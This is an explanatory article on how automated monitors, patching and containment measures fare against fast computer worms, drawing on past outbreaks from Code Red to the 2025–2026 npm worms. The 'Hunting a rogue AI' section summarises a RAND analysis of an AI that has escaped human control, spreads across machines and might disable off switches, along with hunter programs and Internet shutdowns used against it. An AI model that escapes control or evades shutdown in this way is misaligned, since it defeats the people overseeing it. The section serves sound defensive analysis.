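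The average cost of about $152 per task covers more than patching, because the tasks in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also include proving a flaw, judging a warning about one, and correctly linking these results. The same slides report total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw the systems patched, but seven teams were working on the same flaws, so a single system would have spent much less.

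The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. These are too few cases to show that C is much harder to repair, and the systems did about equally well on planted flaws in both languages. Still, C matters a great deal for worms, because it does not prevent the kind of memory overflow that the 1988 worm exploited.

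In an outbreak, a repair system would have an advantage that the competitors lacked, because the worm's own message shows where the flaw is and can be used to test the patch. A system connected to something like Vigilante could therefore skip most of the search. The 45-minute average might be too high for an outbreak, although it covers only patches that teams managed to submit.

Even so, 45 minutes would be too slow for the fast worms. The limits given earlier for detecting the outbreak and preparing a patch were 36 minutes for the Code-Red-like worm and 12 seconds for Slammer. The real Code Red spread more slowly and would have left a little over an hour and a half, so a patch that took 45 minutes to prepare would have been in time only if the monitor had recognised the worm within about the first 50 minutes.

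Language models have become much better at finding flaws since the competition. The best results on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The test does not measure how well models repair flaws, and repairs have not kept up with discoveries.

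### Too many findings to check

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets software companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model to search for flaws. By 2 November, Glasswing had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 7,349 of them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). After he removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. Of these, 4,866 were with the software's maintainers, 193 were waiting to be sent to them, and 217 were marked as fixed.

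Anthropic's own total for the same date is higher, at 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this total includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while the ledger marks only 217 of those as "fixed". The higher total is the better guide to how much software has been repaired, and it puts the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed at about 12 per cent.

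The trend also depends on the count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes after September, while total findings grew by nearly 12,000. But the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched has doubled since May, when Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's figures of 97 patched out of 1,596, or 6 per cent. It doubled even though more than two-thirds of the reports arrived after May, leaving maintainers less time to deal with them. Over the same period, the backlog of unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

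People check the findings, which causes some of the delay. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking.

Estimates of how many findings are real differ widely. Anthropic puts the share at 94.2 per cent, but as KIberblick points out, this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total. The figure also counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws. Curl is only one project, and people have searched it for flaws for years, so its results may be worse than average.

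Severity ratings are another problem. In one comparison that KIberblick cites, the model rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, the ratings do not help anyone decide what to patch first.

KIberblick runs a much smaller search, checks every finding and sends maintainers a demonstration they can reproduce. It says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. Only 15 projects took part and the figure is KIberblick's own, but the result fits the reasoning behind Vigilante's alerts. Maintainers can act much sooner on a report they can test than on one they have to investigate from scratch.

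The AI Cyber Challenge also tested whether systems could tell real warnings from false ones. Zhang and colleagues describe 13 warnings in the format that automatic code checkers use, eight of them valid and five invalid. With so few warnings, one mistake changes a system's accuracy by almost eight percentage points. The task was also narrower than investigating an alarm during an outbreak, so a system that judges code well might still investigate badly. An investigator has to find out which machines are infected, how the worm got in and whether it has taken any passwords, often from incomplete records.

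### Installing the patch

After the maintainers release a patch, the owners of the vulnerable machines still have to install it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are already known to exploit, which owners have the most reason to patch quickly. Patching after Code-Red took only sixteen days, but that was a single flaw during a famous outbreak.

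Attackers start much sooner. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For high-severity flaws, the reported average is three days (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). These figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers went on to exploit, but any flaw a worm uses would be among them.

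If owners install a patch at a steady rate and half have done so after 87 days, only about 0.8 per cent of machines have the patch after the first day. In the earlier model of patching, a worm infects less than 1 per cent of 360,000 vulnerable machines only if the median installation time is at most 8.2 times the worm's doubling time. With a median of 87 days, the worm would have to take more than ten days to double, whereas the Code-Red-like worm doubles in 14 minutes.

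Writing the patch faster would make little difference here. If a system cut a week of programming to 45 minutes, the median machine would get its patch after 87 days instead of 94. Halving the installation time would save more than six weeks.

Patches can still prevent an outbreak if they arrive long before the worm does. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a patch for the flaw that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms used in 2017 had been available for months. Both worms still found plenty of unpatched machines. Their experimental worm could use newly published flaws by reading the public descriptions, so owners might have only days to install a patch before such a worm arrived.

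One proposal is to give defenders access to powerful AI models before everyone else. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked a small group of security experts and forecasters about a four-month head start. The typical respondent expected it to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. At the steady rate described above, nearly 40 per cent of machines would still be unpatched after four months, even if the patch had been ready on the first day. The longer developers took to find the flaw and write the patch, the more machines would still be exposed.

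A monitor can protect a machine sooner by installing a filter while the owner tests the patch. Vigilante's filters need no restart and leave the vulnerable program unchanged, which removes two common reasons for delay. A filter covers only the routes to the flaw that its builder has seen or anticipated, so the machine still needs the patch eventually. The owner also has to let the monitor install filters without approval, because waiting even a few minutes would use up all the time available to stop a worm like Slammer.

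## What can a monitor do on its own authority, and what can go wrong?

A monitor that acts without waiting for a person can slow or cap a machine's new connections, isolate the machine, delete the worm remotely, or release another program to hunt it. The stronger actions can do more against a worm but also do more harm when the monitor is wrong. Monitors also have faults of their own. In 2004 a worm spread through security products, and in 2024 a faulty update to a security product crashed millions of computers.

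### Slowing new connections

An ordinary computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, whereas a worm connects to new ones as fast as it can. Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), used this difference to design a "throttle" that delays only connections to new machines.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a throttle that keeps a list of five recent destinations. Connections to those five go straight through. Any other connection joins a queue, and the throttle releases one destination from the queue each second. If 100 requests are waiting, it refuses all further connections. When harmless software opens several new connections at once, the throttle usually delays them only briefly.

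The Nimda worm of 2001 filled the queue in a quarter of a second, and only one of its connections got out. A test worm that tried 20 new machines a second ran for 5.4 seconds and made five connections, while Slammer lasted 0.02 seconds and made none.

A worm that tries just under one new machine a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle doesn't stop it. If the Code-Red-like worm in the earlier simulations slowed from ten probes a second to one, its contact rate β would fall to a tenth. Infections would still grow as e^(βt), but they would double every 2.3 hours instead of every 14 minutes, and the worm would take 27 hours to reach 1 per cent of its victims instead of 2.7. Williamson, in *IM security virus throttling in scale free networks*, accepts that throttling can't stop a virus and recommends using it to slow one until signatures arrive.

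Twenty-seven hours is plenty of time to write a signature. But on the company network described earlier, one address in 66 is vulnerable, so a throttled machine would find another vulnerable machine about once a minute. The worm would reach 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines in two and a half minutes.

### When only some machines have the limit

Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines, running each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time, although they reduced the worm's traffic. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda reached only about half of the machines in 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread.

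Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005), in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies*, explain why partial coverage does so little. If a fraction α of machines have a limit that reduces their contact rate to β₁, the average contact rate is

αβ₁ + (1 − α)β

If α is the fraction of machines with limits and β is the worm's unrestricted rate of spread, even a perfect limit (β₁ = 0) only reduces that rate to (1 − α)β. Limits on half of the machines therefore slow a worm by at most a factor of two, and limits on 90 per cent by at most a factor of ten. If the limits let through one probe in ten, 90 per cent coverage slows the worm by only about a factor of five.

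Owners also have little reason to install a throttle, because it protects other people's machines. In the model, a machine with a throttle is just as likely to catch the worm as one without. A filter protects the machine behind it, so Brumley and colleagues preferred to combine filters with another defence that benefits its owner, randomising where a program keeps things in memory. An attack then has to guess the right location. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and every machine has this defence, the worm spreads 1/p times more slowly. They assumed that p was one in 65,536. A worm can keep guessing, so each machine should also refuse a sender after a few failures. Their simulations set the limit at ten.

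Routers can apply limits for many machines at once. In *Protecting Networks from Single-Packet Worms*, Irwin simulated networks in which some routers throttled or filtered a worm after forwarding five of its packets. In realistic settings, these routers protected more than half of the network, or more than 80 per cent if they warned each other. Irwin assumed that the routers recognised the worm perfectly, but in some cases they recognised it too slowly to provide noticeable protection.

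### Capping the total number of connections

A worm can evade a speed limit by spreading slowly, but a limit on the total number of machines it contacts still applies. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) calculated how low that limit has to be.

Suppose that each infected machine may contact M random addresses before the monitor removes it from the network. Each probe finds a vulnerable machine with probability p = N/2^32, so an infected machine finds Mp victims on average. As with blacklisting, the outbreak dies out if that average is below 1, so the condition is

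M < 2^32/N

For 360,000 vulnerable machines, the cap is about 11,930 addresses, regardless of the worm's speed. A worm that sends ten probes a second reaches the cap in 20 minutes and one that sends a probe a minute takes eight days, but both find the same number of victims on average.

If s machines are infected at the start, the worm infects an average of s/(1 − Mp) machines in total. With ten initial infections and a cap of 10,000, Mp is 0.84 and the average is about 60. Sellke and colleagues simulated this case 1,000 times, and in about 95 per cent of the runs the worm infected fewer than 150 machines. In one run it infected about 300, but no more than 30 were spreading it at any moment. With a cap of 5,000, their formula gives a 95 per cent chance that the total is at most 27.

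In one month of connections recorded at a research laboratory, 97 per cent of the 1,645 machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A monthly cap of 5,000 addresses per machine would therefore have affected none of them.

Sellke and colleagues say the cap can contain a worm without detecting it, but their scheme needs a thorough check of each machine when it reaches its cap and at the end of each month, before the count restarts. If the monthly check misses the worm, the machine gets a new allowance. A worm that sent a probe every four and a half minutes would stay under a cap of 10,000 a month. If every check missed it, the number of infected machines would double about every 25 days.

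The cap also has to be much lower where vulnerable machines are common. On the company network, it is 65, which some healthy machines would exceed. Against a worm with an accurate list of targets, even a cap of two connections is too high. As with throttles, partial deployment is a problem because infected machines without a cap keep spreading the worm.

### Isolating a machine for a short time

Cutting off a suspicious machine stops all its probes. If staff must inspect the machine before the monitor reconnects it, a false positive can keep a healthy machine offline for hours. Zou and colleagues think this is why people hesitate to automate isolation. In their scheme, the monitor isolates a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and reconnects it after a fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. Where possible, the monitor blocks only the service that triggered the alarm.

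Suppose the monitor takes five minutes on average to notice an infected machine and then isolates it for ten. An infected machine would spend about two-thirds of its time in isolation, so the number of machines infected by a worm like Code Red would double roughly every 40 minutes instead of every 14. A healthy machine that triggers one false alarm a day would lose ten minutes.

Permanently isolating infected machines after five minutes would end the outbreak, since an infected machine takes 20 minutes on average to find a victim. Releasing machines automatically makes false positives tolerable, but the outbreak is no longer certain to end. Staff can improve the odds by using the ten minutes before release to inspect the machines most likely to be infected and keep the infected ones offline.

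### Removing a worm remotely

A company can isolate machines on its own network, but it generally needs the owner's permission or legal authority to delete a worm from someone else's computer. Since 2016, US court rules have allowed a judge to issue a single warrant for remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts.

The FBI has used court orders this way several times. In 2011 it replaced the servers that controlled Coreflood and sent infected machines a command to stop the malware. In 2021 it deleted scripts called "web shells" from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers, where intruders had left them as a way back in. It didn't patch the servers or search them for anything else. In 2023 it took over the network that controlled Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and directed machines to download an uninstaller.

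In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had removed a version of PlugX, which spread on USB drives, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The French security company Sekoia had taken over the address of the malware's control server in September 2023 and found that it would delete itself on command. French authorities started removing the malware in July 2024, and the first of nine US warrants followed in August. The FBI tested the command beforehand to make sure it would not interfere with the computers' normal functions.

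Eleven months passed between Sekoia's takeover and the first US warrant, so a process like this can clean up after an outbreak but can't stop a fast one. In the Coreflood, Qakbot and PlugX cases, the authorities also relied on the malware accepting commands from a server. The PARC researchers had built a stop command into their worms, and WannaCry happened to contain a kill switch, but Slammer didn't accept commands.

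### Worms that fight worms

A counter-worm enters machines through the same flaw as the worm it targets, removes that worm and installs the patch. In theory this solves the problem of slow patching, because a counter-worm spreads exponentially, like patches that machines pass to each other, and can also reach machines that nobody maintains.

In August 2003, the Welchia worm, also called Nachi, infected computers through the same Windows flaw as the Blaster worm. It deleted Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch, but it didn't always manage to install it. Its author also wrote it to remove itself in 2004.

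The Welchia worm reached the US Navy and Marine Corps network at 3:05 p.m. on 18 August. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. A Navy captain told Nextgov, in *Attack of the worms* (2003), that it had acted as an unintentional denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic. The Navy said the worm had affected only the unclassified part of the network and, according to IT World Canada, corrected earlier statements that the network had gone offline.

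A month later, the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants stopped for nine hours, and nobody anywhere could get a US visa. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that a message to embassies mentioned Welchia at one facility, but that officials did not publicly name the program responsible.

The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch for about a month and was preparing to install it when Welchia arrived. The contractor running the network began installing a signature within minutes of its release, but Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reports that this was too late for many users. Welchia caused the kind of disruption that the Navy was testing the patch to avoid, though supporters of counter-worms could argue that the Navy's caution had also left the machines open to Blaster, which might have done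 more damage.

Nicholas Weaver, who worked on the scan detector described earlier, wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. A better-designed counter-worm might avoid flooding networks by entering only machines that attacked it, since it would then do little searching. It would still change computers without their owners' consent and without being tested on their particular software, and its author would have no sure way to recall it. It might also arrive too late, because a worm can patch the flaw it used to get in and so lock the counter-worm out.

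### Hunting a rogue AI

Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers similar programs in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper deals with a far more extreme case, in which an AI system has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens human survival. Vermeer examines options that the United States might carry out quickly and alone.

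One option is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another is a "hunter/killer AI", which would follow the rogue system from machine to machine and delete it. Either program would have to break into computers as skilfully as its target. The hunter would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer doubts it could then beat an opponent without such restrictions. The hunter might make up for this with more computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. An off switch would help people remove digital vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

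Shutting down the Internet might stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Withdraw the routes by which networks find each other. This would require control of nearly all of the largest backbone providers, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- Shut down the root servers of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States, so this may be more practical. Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, though, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
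- Disconnect the physical links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links.

None of these would remove the AI from machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the Internet. The shutdown would also interrupt payments, public safety services and industrial control systems.

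Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable. Hunting programs look somewhat more promising than a shutdown, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control. International planning before a crisis would allow more targeted responses. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated White House meeting about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants found that they needed to know who was behind the attack to shape an international response. A hunting program that crossed borders before anyone knew who was responsible could easily look like an attack itself.

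AI companies have since begun to build emergency stops, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Accidental losses of control may be easier to stop, and Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes automatic circuit-breakers for those where people can still regain control, though at great cost.

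### When the monitor causes the damage

A monitor reads traffic from strangers and often has extensive control over the machine it protects, so a flaw in it is useful to an attacker. The Witty worm of March 2004 exploited a flaw in the code that security products from Internet Security Systems used to inspect messages from the ICQ chat service. A single packet was enough to take over the machine.

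Witty appeared about a day after the flaw it exploited became public. CAIDA found that it started from about 110 machines and infected around 12,000, nearly all of the vulnerable population, within 45 minutes. The victims had all installed a firewall or intrusion detector. Each copy of the worm repeatedly sent 20,000 packets and then overwrote a randomly chosen piece of the disk.

A connection cap could easily have stopped Witty, because only 12,000 machines were vulnerable and an infected one needed about 358,000 probes on average to find a victim. But if the security product on the same machine had enforced the cap, Witty could have switched the cap off. It is safer to enforce the cap on a separate network device, as long as that device doesn't run the same vulnerable code.

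A monitor can also do great damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a file with new rules for recognising attacks. One rule used 21 input values, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That is more than 100 times the number that Slammer infected. Many machines crashed again each time they started and could not download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

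CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent these rule files to everyone at once to respond quickly to new attacks. Stopping a worm requires fast updates, but any mistakes in those updates spread just as fast.

### The cost of waiting for approval

In a staged rollout, the monitor sends an update to a small group of machines first, and sends it to the rest only if those machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came so quickly that a first stage of a few minutes would probably have revealed the problem. A stage must last longer to catch faults that appear only after hours of use.

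Human approval can catch a different kind of mistake, such as a filter that works as designed but blocks a company's payroll. Either precaution adds to the reaction time, and the worm keeps growing. The table shows how much an outbreak that starts from one machine grows during the wait:

| Wait | Real Code-Red (doubles every 37 minutes) | Simulated Code-Red (14 minutes) | Slammer (8.5 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
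| 1 minute | 2 per cent larger | 5 per cent larger | 130 times as large |
| 10 minutes | 1.2 times as large | 1.6 times as large | Nearly all vulnerable machines |
| 1 hour | 3 times as large | 20 times as large | Nearly all vulnerable machines |
| 8 hours | 8,000 times as large | Nearly all vulnerable machines | Nearly all vulnerable machines |

With either version of Code-Red, a monitor can wait ten minutes for someone on duty to approve a response, but it can't wait until morning. With Slammer, even one minute is too long. Frequent false alarms slow approval further. If a company gets 70 a day, as in the earlier example, and each takes ten minutes to investigate, the work fills nearly 12 hours. If staff approve every request to keep up, the approval step delays the response without making it much safer.

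Whether to wait depends on the action as well as the worm. Suppose that an alarm has a probability q of being real, that waiting adds a loss L if it is, and that acting at once does harm H if it isn't. If a person would always decide correctly, acting at once is better when

qL > (1 − q)H

When one alarm in 100 is real, L has to be more than 99 times H. Isolating one office computer for ten minutes does so little harm that it can easily meet this condition. An update that might crash every machine a company owns will rarely meet it, unless the worm is about to do comparable damage.

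A monitor can reduce H by starting with a temporary block and asking a person whether to continue it. Its owner can also limit how many machines the monitor may isolate in an hour without approval, so that a faulty detector can't shut down the whole company. The limit has to be high enough for the monitor to contain the early stages of a real outbreak.

Before applying an update, each machine could load the new file in an isolated copy of its own software, much as machines that receive a Vigilante alert test it. CrowdStrike's file would have crashed the copy and left the machine running. If the copy is already running, the test might take only seconds, leaving time to use the update even against Slammer.

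## What stopped the outbreaks of the past?

No automated monitor ended any of the big Internet outbreaks between 2001 and 2017. Most stopped growing because the worm had few machines left to infect, or because of something in its own code. Monitors had more success inside single networks. Since 2025, security companies have spotted several package-registry worms within minutes or hours, but removing the infected packages has sometimes taken much longer.

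### Code Red and its timer

Microsoft patched the flaw in its web server software on 26 June 2001, sixteen days before Code Red appeared. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, explains that the first version spread slowly because every copy started its random number generator from the same value. All copies tried the same addresses in the same order, so they mostly reached machines that were already infected or not vulnerable. A version without this mistake appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and infected 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours.

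The researchers saw a rush of probes into a large range of unused addresses they monitored, but they had no way to use this observation to block the traffic. At 16:30, a filter on a campus router cut off outside traffic to those addresses to relieve congestion. Because the router sat in front of the monitor, the filter also stopped the probes from reaching the monitor. For the rest of the day, the researchers had to rely on the router's sampled logs and on two smaller networks.

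The usual doubling time of 37 minutes may be slightly too long for that day. At that rate, new infections in the susceptible-infected model would peak at βN/4, or about 1,700 a minute. The measured peak was over 2,000, which implies a doubling time of 31 minutes or less. Working backwards from the peak, at about 16:30, suggests that between 60 and 240 machines already had the new version at 10:00. The worm would then have reached 1 per cent of its victims two and a half to three hours later. If a monitor had detected the worm at the first visible change, defenders would have had that long to get a filter running across the Internet.

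Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and flood the White House website with traffic instead. Most infected machines stopped spreading it in the last hour before midnight UTC. By then the worm had slowed down because it was running out of machines to infect, so the timer prevented relatively few infections. According to SpaceDaily, the flood failed because the White House webmaster was warned in time and changed the site's IP address.

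The worm started spreading again on 1 August and infected about 275,000 machines that day. Moore and colleagues think patching explains most of the drop from July. They tested 10,000 of the machines infected in July each day and found that the patched share rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. It jumped from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm returned.

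### Slammer's traffic jam

The Slammer worm started spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. Within about three minutes, long before anyone blocked it, its own traffic had filled the network links it needed to spread. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes both its speed and its slowdown to the way it sent probes.

Unlike Code Red, Slammer did not have to wait for replies, so it could send probes as fast as the infected machine's Internet link allowed, about 30,000 a second on a 100-megabit connection. Once a link was full, infecting another machine behind it added no probes, because the machines shared the same capacity. At the peak, the worm's 404-byte packets added up to roughly 180 gigabits a second. Some networks failed under the load, which cut off the infected machines inside them.

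The congestion delayed Slammer by several minutes but saved few machines. Many sites blocked the port (a numbered entry point) that the worm used within an hour. That was fast for people responding on a Saturday, but an hour is about 44 times the 81 seconds available for a filter. The filters relieved the congestion, but *Slammer Worm Dissection* concludes that they did nothing to limit the spread.

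Conditions for filtering were nearly ideal because the worm was easy to recognise and few people needed the port it used. If it had used the port for web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

Slammer's author made mistakes in its random-number generator, so each copy could reach only part of the Internet. Different copies covered different parts, so the mistakes protected no one. They also made monitoring harder, since many copies never probed the researchers' addresses, and nobody could accurately count the victims in the first minutes.

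### Three worms on one network

A monitor can do more when it covers a single network and its operators can disconnect machines. *What I learned about managing worm outbreaks… 14 years ago* (Riden, 2017) describes how one organisation's defences improved over three outbreaks.

When Blaster arrived on 12 August 2003, only about a quarter of the organisation's desktop computers had the patch. A newly installed intrusion detection system picked up scanning from two machines. The scanning rose from almost nothing at 7:40 a.m. to 20,000 packets a minute an hour later. Staff slowed the worm by blocking the method it used to copy itself, but the routers ran the filter so slowly that the network became almost unusable. People ended up patching most machines by hand, using the detection system's alerts to find the infected ones.

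By the time Welchia arrived, the staff had a patching system that could reach 90 per cent of desktops in a few weeks, and they soon had scripts that removed the worm from any machine that scanned too much. If a script failed, they switched off the machine's network connection, which forced its owner to call the help desk. Enough machines were still unpatched for Welchia to crash the network.

The Sasser worm caused little disruption on the network in 2004. Riden had read about it online on the Sunday night, about twelve hours before it arrived, and used the time to prepare the scripts and a rule to interrupt its file transfers.

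The monitor's contribution to this success is hard to judge, because most machines already had the patch and the staff had a warning. The three defences also depended on each other. Patching kept the outbreak small enough for the monitor to work, and Riden thinks a somewhat larger infection would have brought down the network and stopped the automatic clean-up.

### Conficker and the race for web addresses

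Defenders had months to deal with Conficker but only partly contained it. The worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released an emergency patch for the Windows flaw it used, and had infected millions of machines by January. Later versions also guessed weak passwords and spread on USB drives, so they could infect patched machines too.

Every day, each machine infected with the Conficker worm calculated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Researchers worked out the calculation, so they could predict the addresses and register them before the worm's creators did. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies and organisations that run the Internet's naming system formed the Conficker Working Group to do this together. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national and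 other domains, and the group had to persuade registries around the world to block them.

By blocking the addresses, the group kept Conficker's authors from using most of the infected machines, though a later version could also pass updates directly from one machine to another. Blocking did not remove the worm or close the routes by which it spread, and millions of machines remained infected for years. The group also had more time than it would have had against Slammer, because the infected machines were most dangerous if they received new instructions, and the authors took months to build each new way of sending them.

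### WannaCry's accidental switch

WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding payment on Friday, 12 May 2017. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address so that he could track infected machines. He learned only afterwards that this had stopped most of the outbreak. Halstead and Righetti estimate that he registered it about seven hours after the outbreak began.

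Hutchins was collecting data on the worm, a normal part of a monitor's job, and the response worked by luck. Automatic blocking could have made things worse. If a company's monitor had blocked the strange address because malicious software was contacting it, the worm would have received no answer and kept spreading. Copies on networks that could not reach the address directly also kept spreading.

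Halstead and Righetti, writing for the research centre GovAI, estimate that the outbreak doubled every 1.2 hours. At that rate, seven more hours would have multiplied the infections by about 57. The damage would not necessarily have grown as much, because the worm might have run short of unpatched machines it could reach, and companies were already patching and disconnecting computers. The remaining victims might also have had better backups, or less to lose.

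The growth rate probably changed during the day. A single infection that grows 57-fold produces 57 infected machines, but the usual estimate for WannaCry is more than 200,000. Either the worm started on thousands of machines or it spread much faster at first.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused around $1 billion in damage and NotPetya around $10 billion. They think worst-case versions of these attacks, with modest changes to the code, could plausibly have caused about $100 billion. They describe their figures as order-of-magnitude guides, since much of the evidence is fragmentary.

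### NotPetya inside company networks

NotPetya, which appeared in June 2017, entered many companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Inside a network, it used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines. If it found an administrator's password on one unpatched computer, it could use that password to infect hundreds of others that had been patched against the flaw.

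The worm brought down one large bank's network in 45 seconds, according to ISSP, a Ukrainian security company that helped victims. Nobody could have investigated an alarm and approved a block in that time. Limiting which machines an administrator's account could reach would not have required detecting the worm, but the limit had to be in place beforehand.

NotPetya had no Internet-wide kill switch like WannaCry's. It mainly looked for machines on the victim's own network and those connected to it, so it stopped spreading as it ran out of machines within reach. Halstead and Righetti note that its design limited the damage outside Ukraine, but that foreign companies with offices there still suffered severely. The attackers' choice of targets probably protected more networks than any monitoring system did.

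### Shai-Hulud and the package registries

Package worms spread in bursts. The npm registry distributes packages of JavaScript code, and developers often store a token, a kind of password for programs, that lets them publish new versions automatically. The first Shai-Hulud worm searched for such a token whenever somebody installed an infected package. If it found one, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could change. It could then spread further only when another developer with a token installed one of them.

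Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the first infected package appeared at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September 2025. By 16 September, researchers had counted at least 187, including some belonging to CrowdStrike. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido had seen no newly infected packages for about six hours by then, but he warned that the worm could resume spreading when people on the US east coast started work.

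GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Every copy of the worm had to pass through npm, so GitHub could filter content there. Defenders against Code Red had no such point. The filtering probably helped to end the outbreak, as did developers who removed packages and cancelled tokens, but the effects are hard to separate.

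A second version struck on 24 November. It could add itself to as many as 100 packages per victim, and Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages in 1,092 versions. The software company Postman was one of the victims, and Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, gives its timeline, converted here to UTC and combined with times from other sources:

- 00:04: Attackers compromise packages from AsyncAPI, a project whose code Postman uses.
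- 03:16: Aikido's system flags the worm, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*.
- 04:11: Infected packages from the software company PostHog appear. They stay available until 09:30, as ilert's *Postmortem Library* records.
- 05:00: An automatic build at Postman installs an infected AsyncAPI package. Within 15 minutes, the worm publishes three infected versions of each of 17 Postman packages.
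- 08:05: Postman staff report unusual publishing.
- 08:32: Postman cancels the stolen token.
- 10:11: Postman finishes identifying the infected packages and removes 13 of them.
- 15:56: npm staff remove the infected versions of the other four, which Postman could not delete because other packages depended on them.

If these times are right, Aikido's system flagged the worm an hour and 44 minutes before Postman installed it, but the alarm did not lead anyone to block the worm in time. According to Aikido, the researcher who first saw the alarm thought it must be a false positive.

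A person could have responded in the five hours between the attack on AsyncAPI and Postman's build, but the 15 minutes between that build and the last infected Postman package were too short, at least for someone who had not yet noticed anything. Chehab says the packages were available for about six hours, but the timeline shows that nearly eleven passed before the last one was removed. The security firm Wiz told CyberScoop that it had found several environments that downloaded infected packages before their removal.

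Postman could have avoided the infection without a monitor. The build had no lockfile to fix each package's version, so it fetched the newest version. The 17 packages also lacked a setting that would have required a person to confirm each release.

### Faster detection in 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, in six minutes. Linsley (2026) reports in *Postmortem* that a researcher at the security company StepSecurity detected them within 20 minutes. TanStack then marked the versions as unsafe and worked with npm to remove them. This was much faster than in November, though it depended on an outside researcher rather than the registry.

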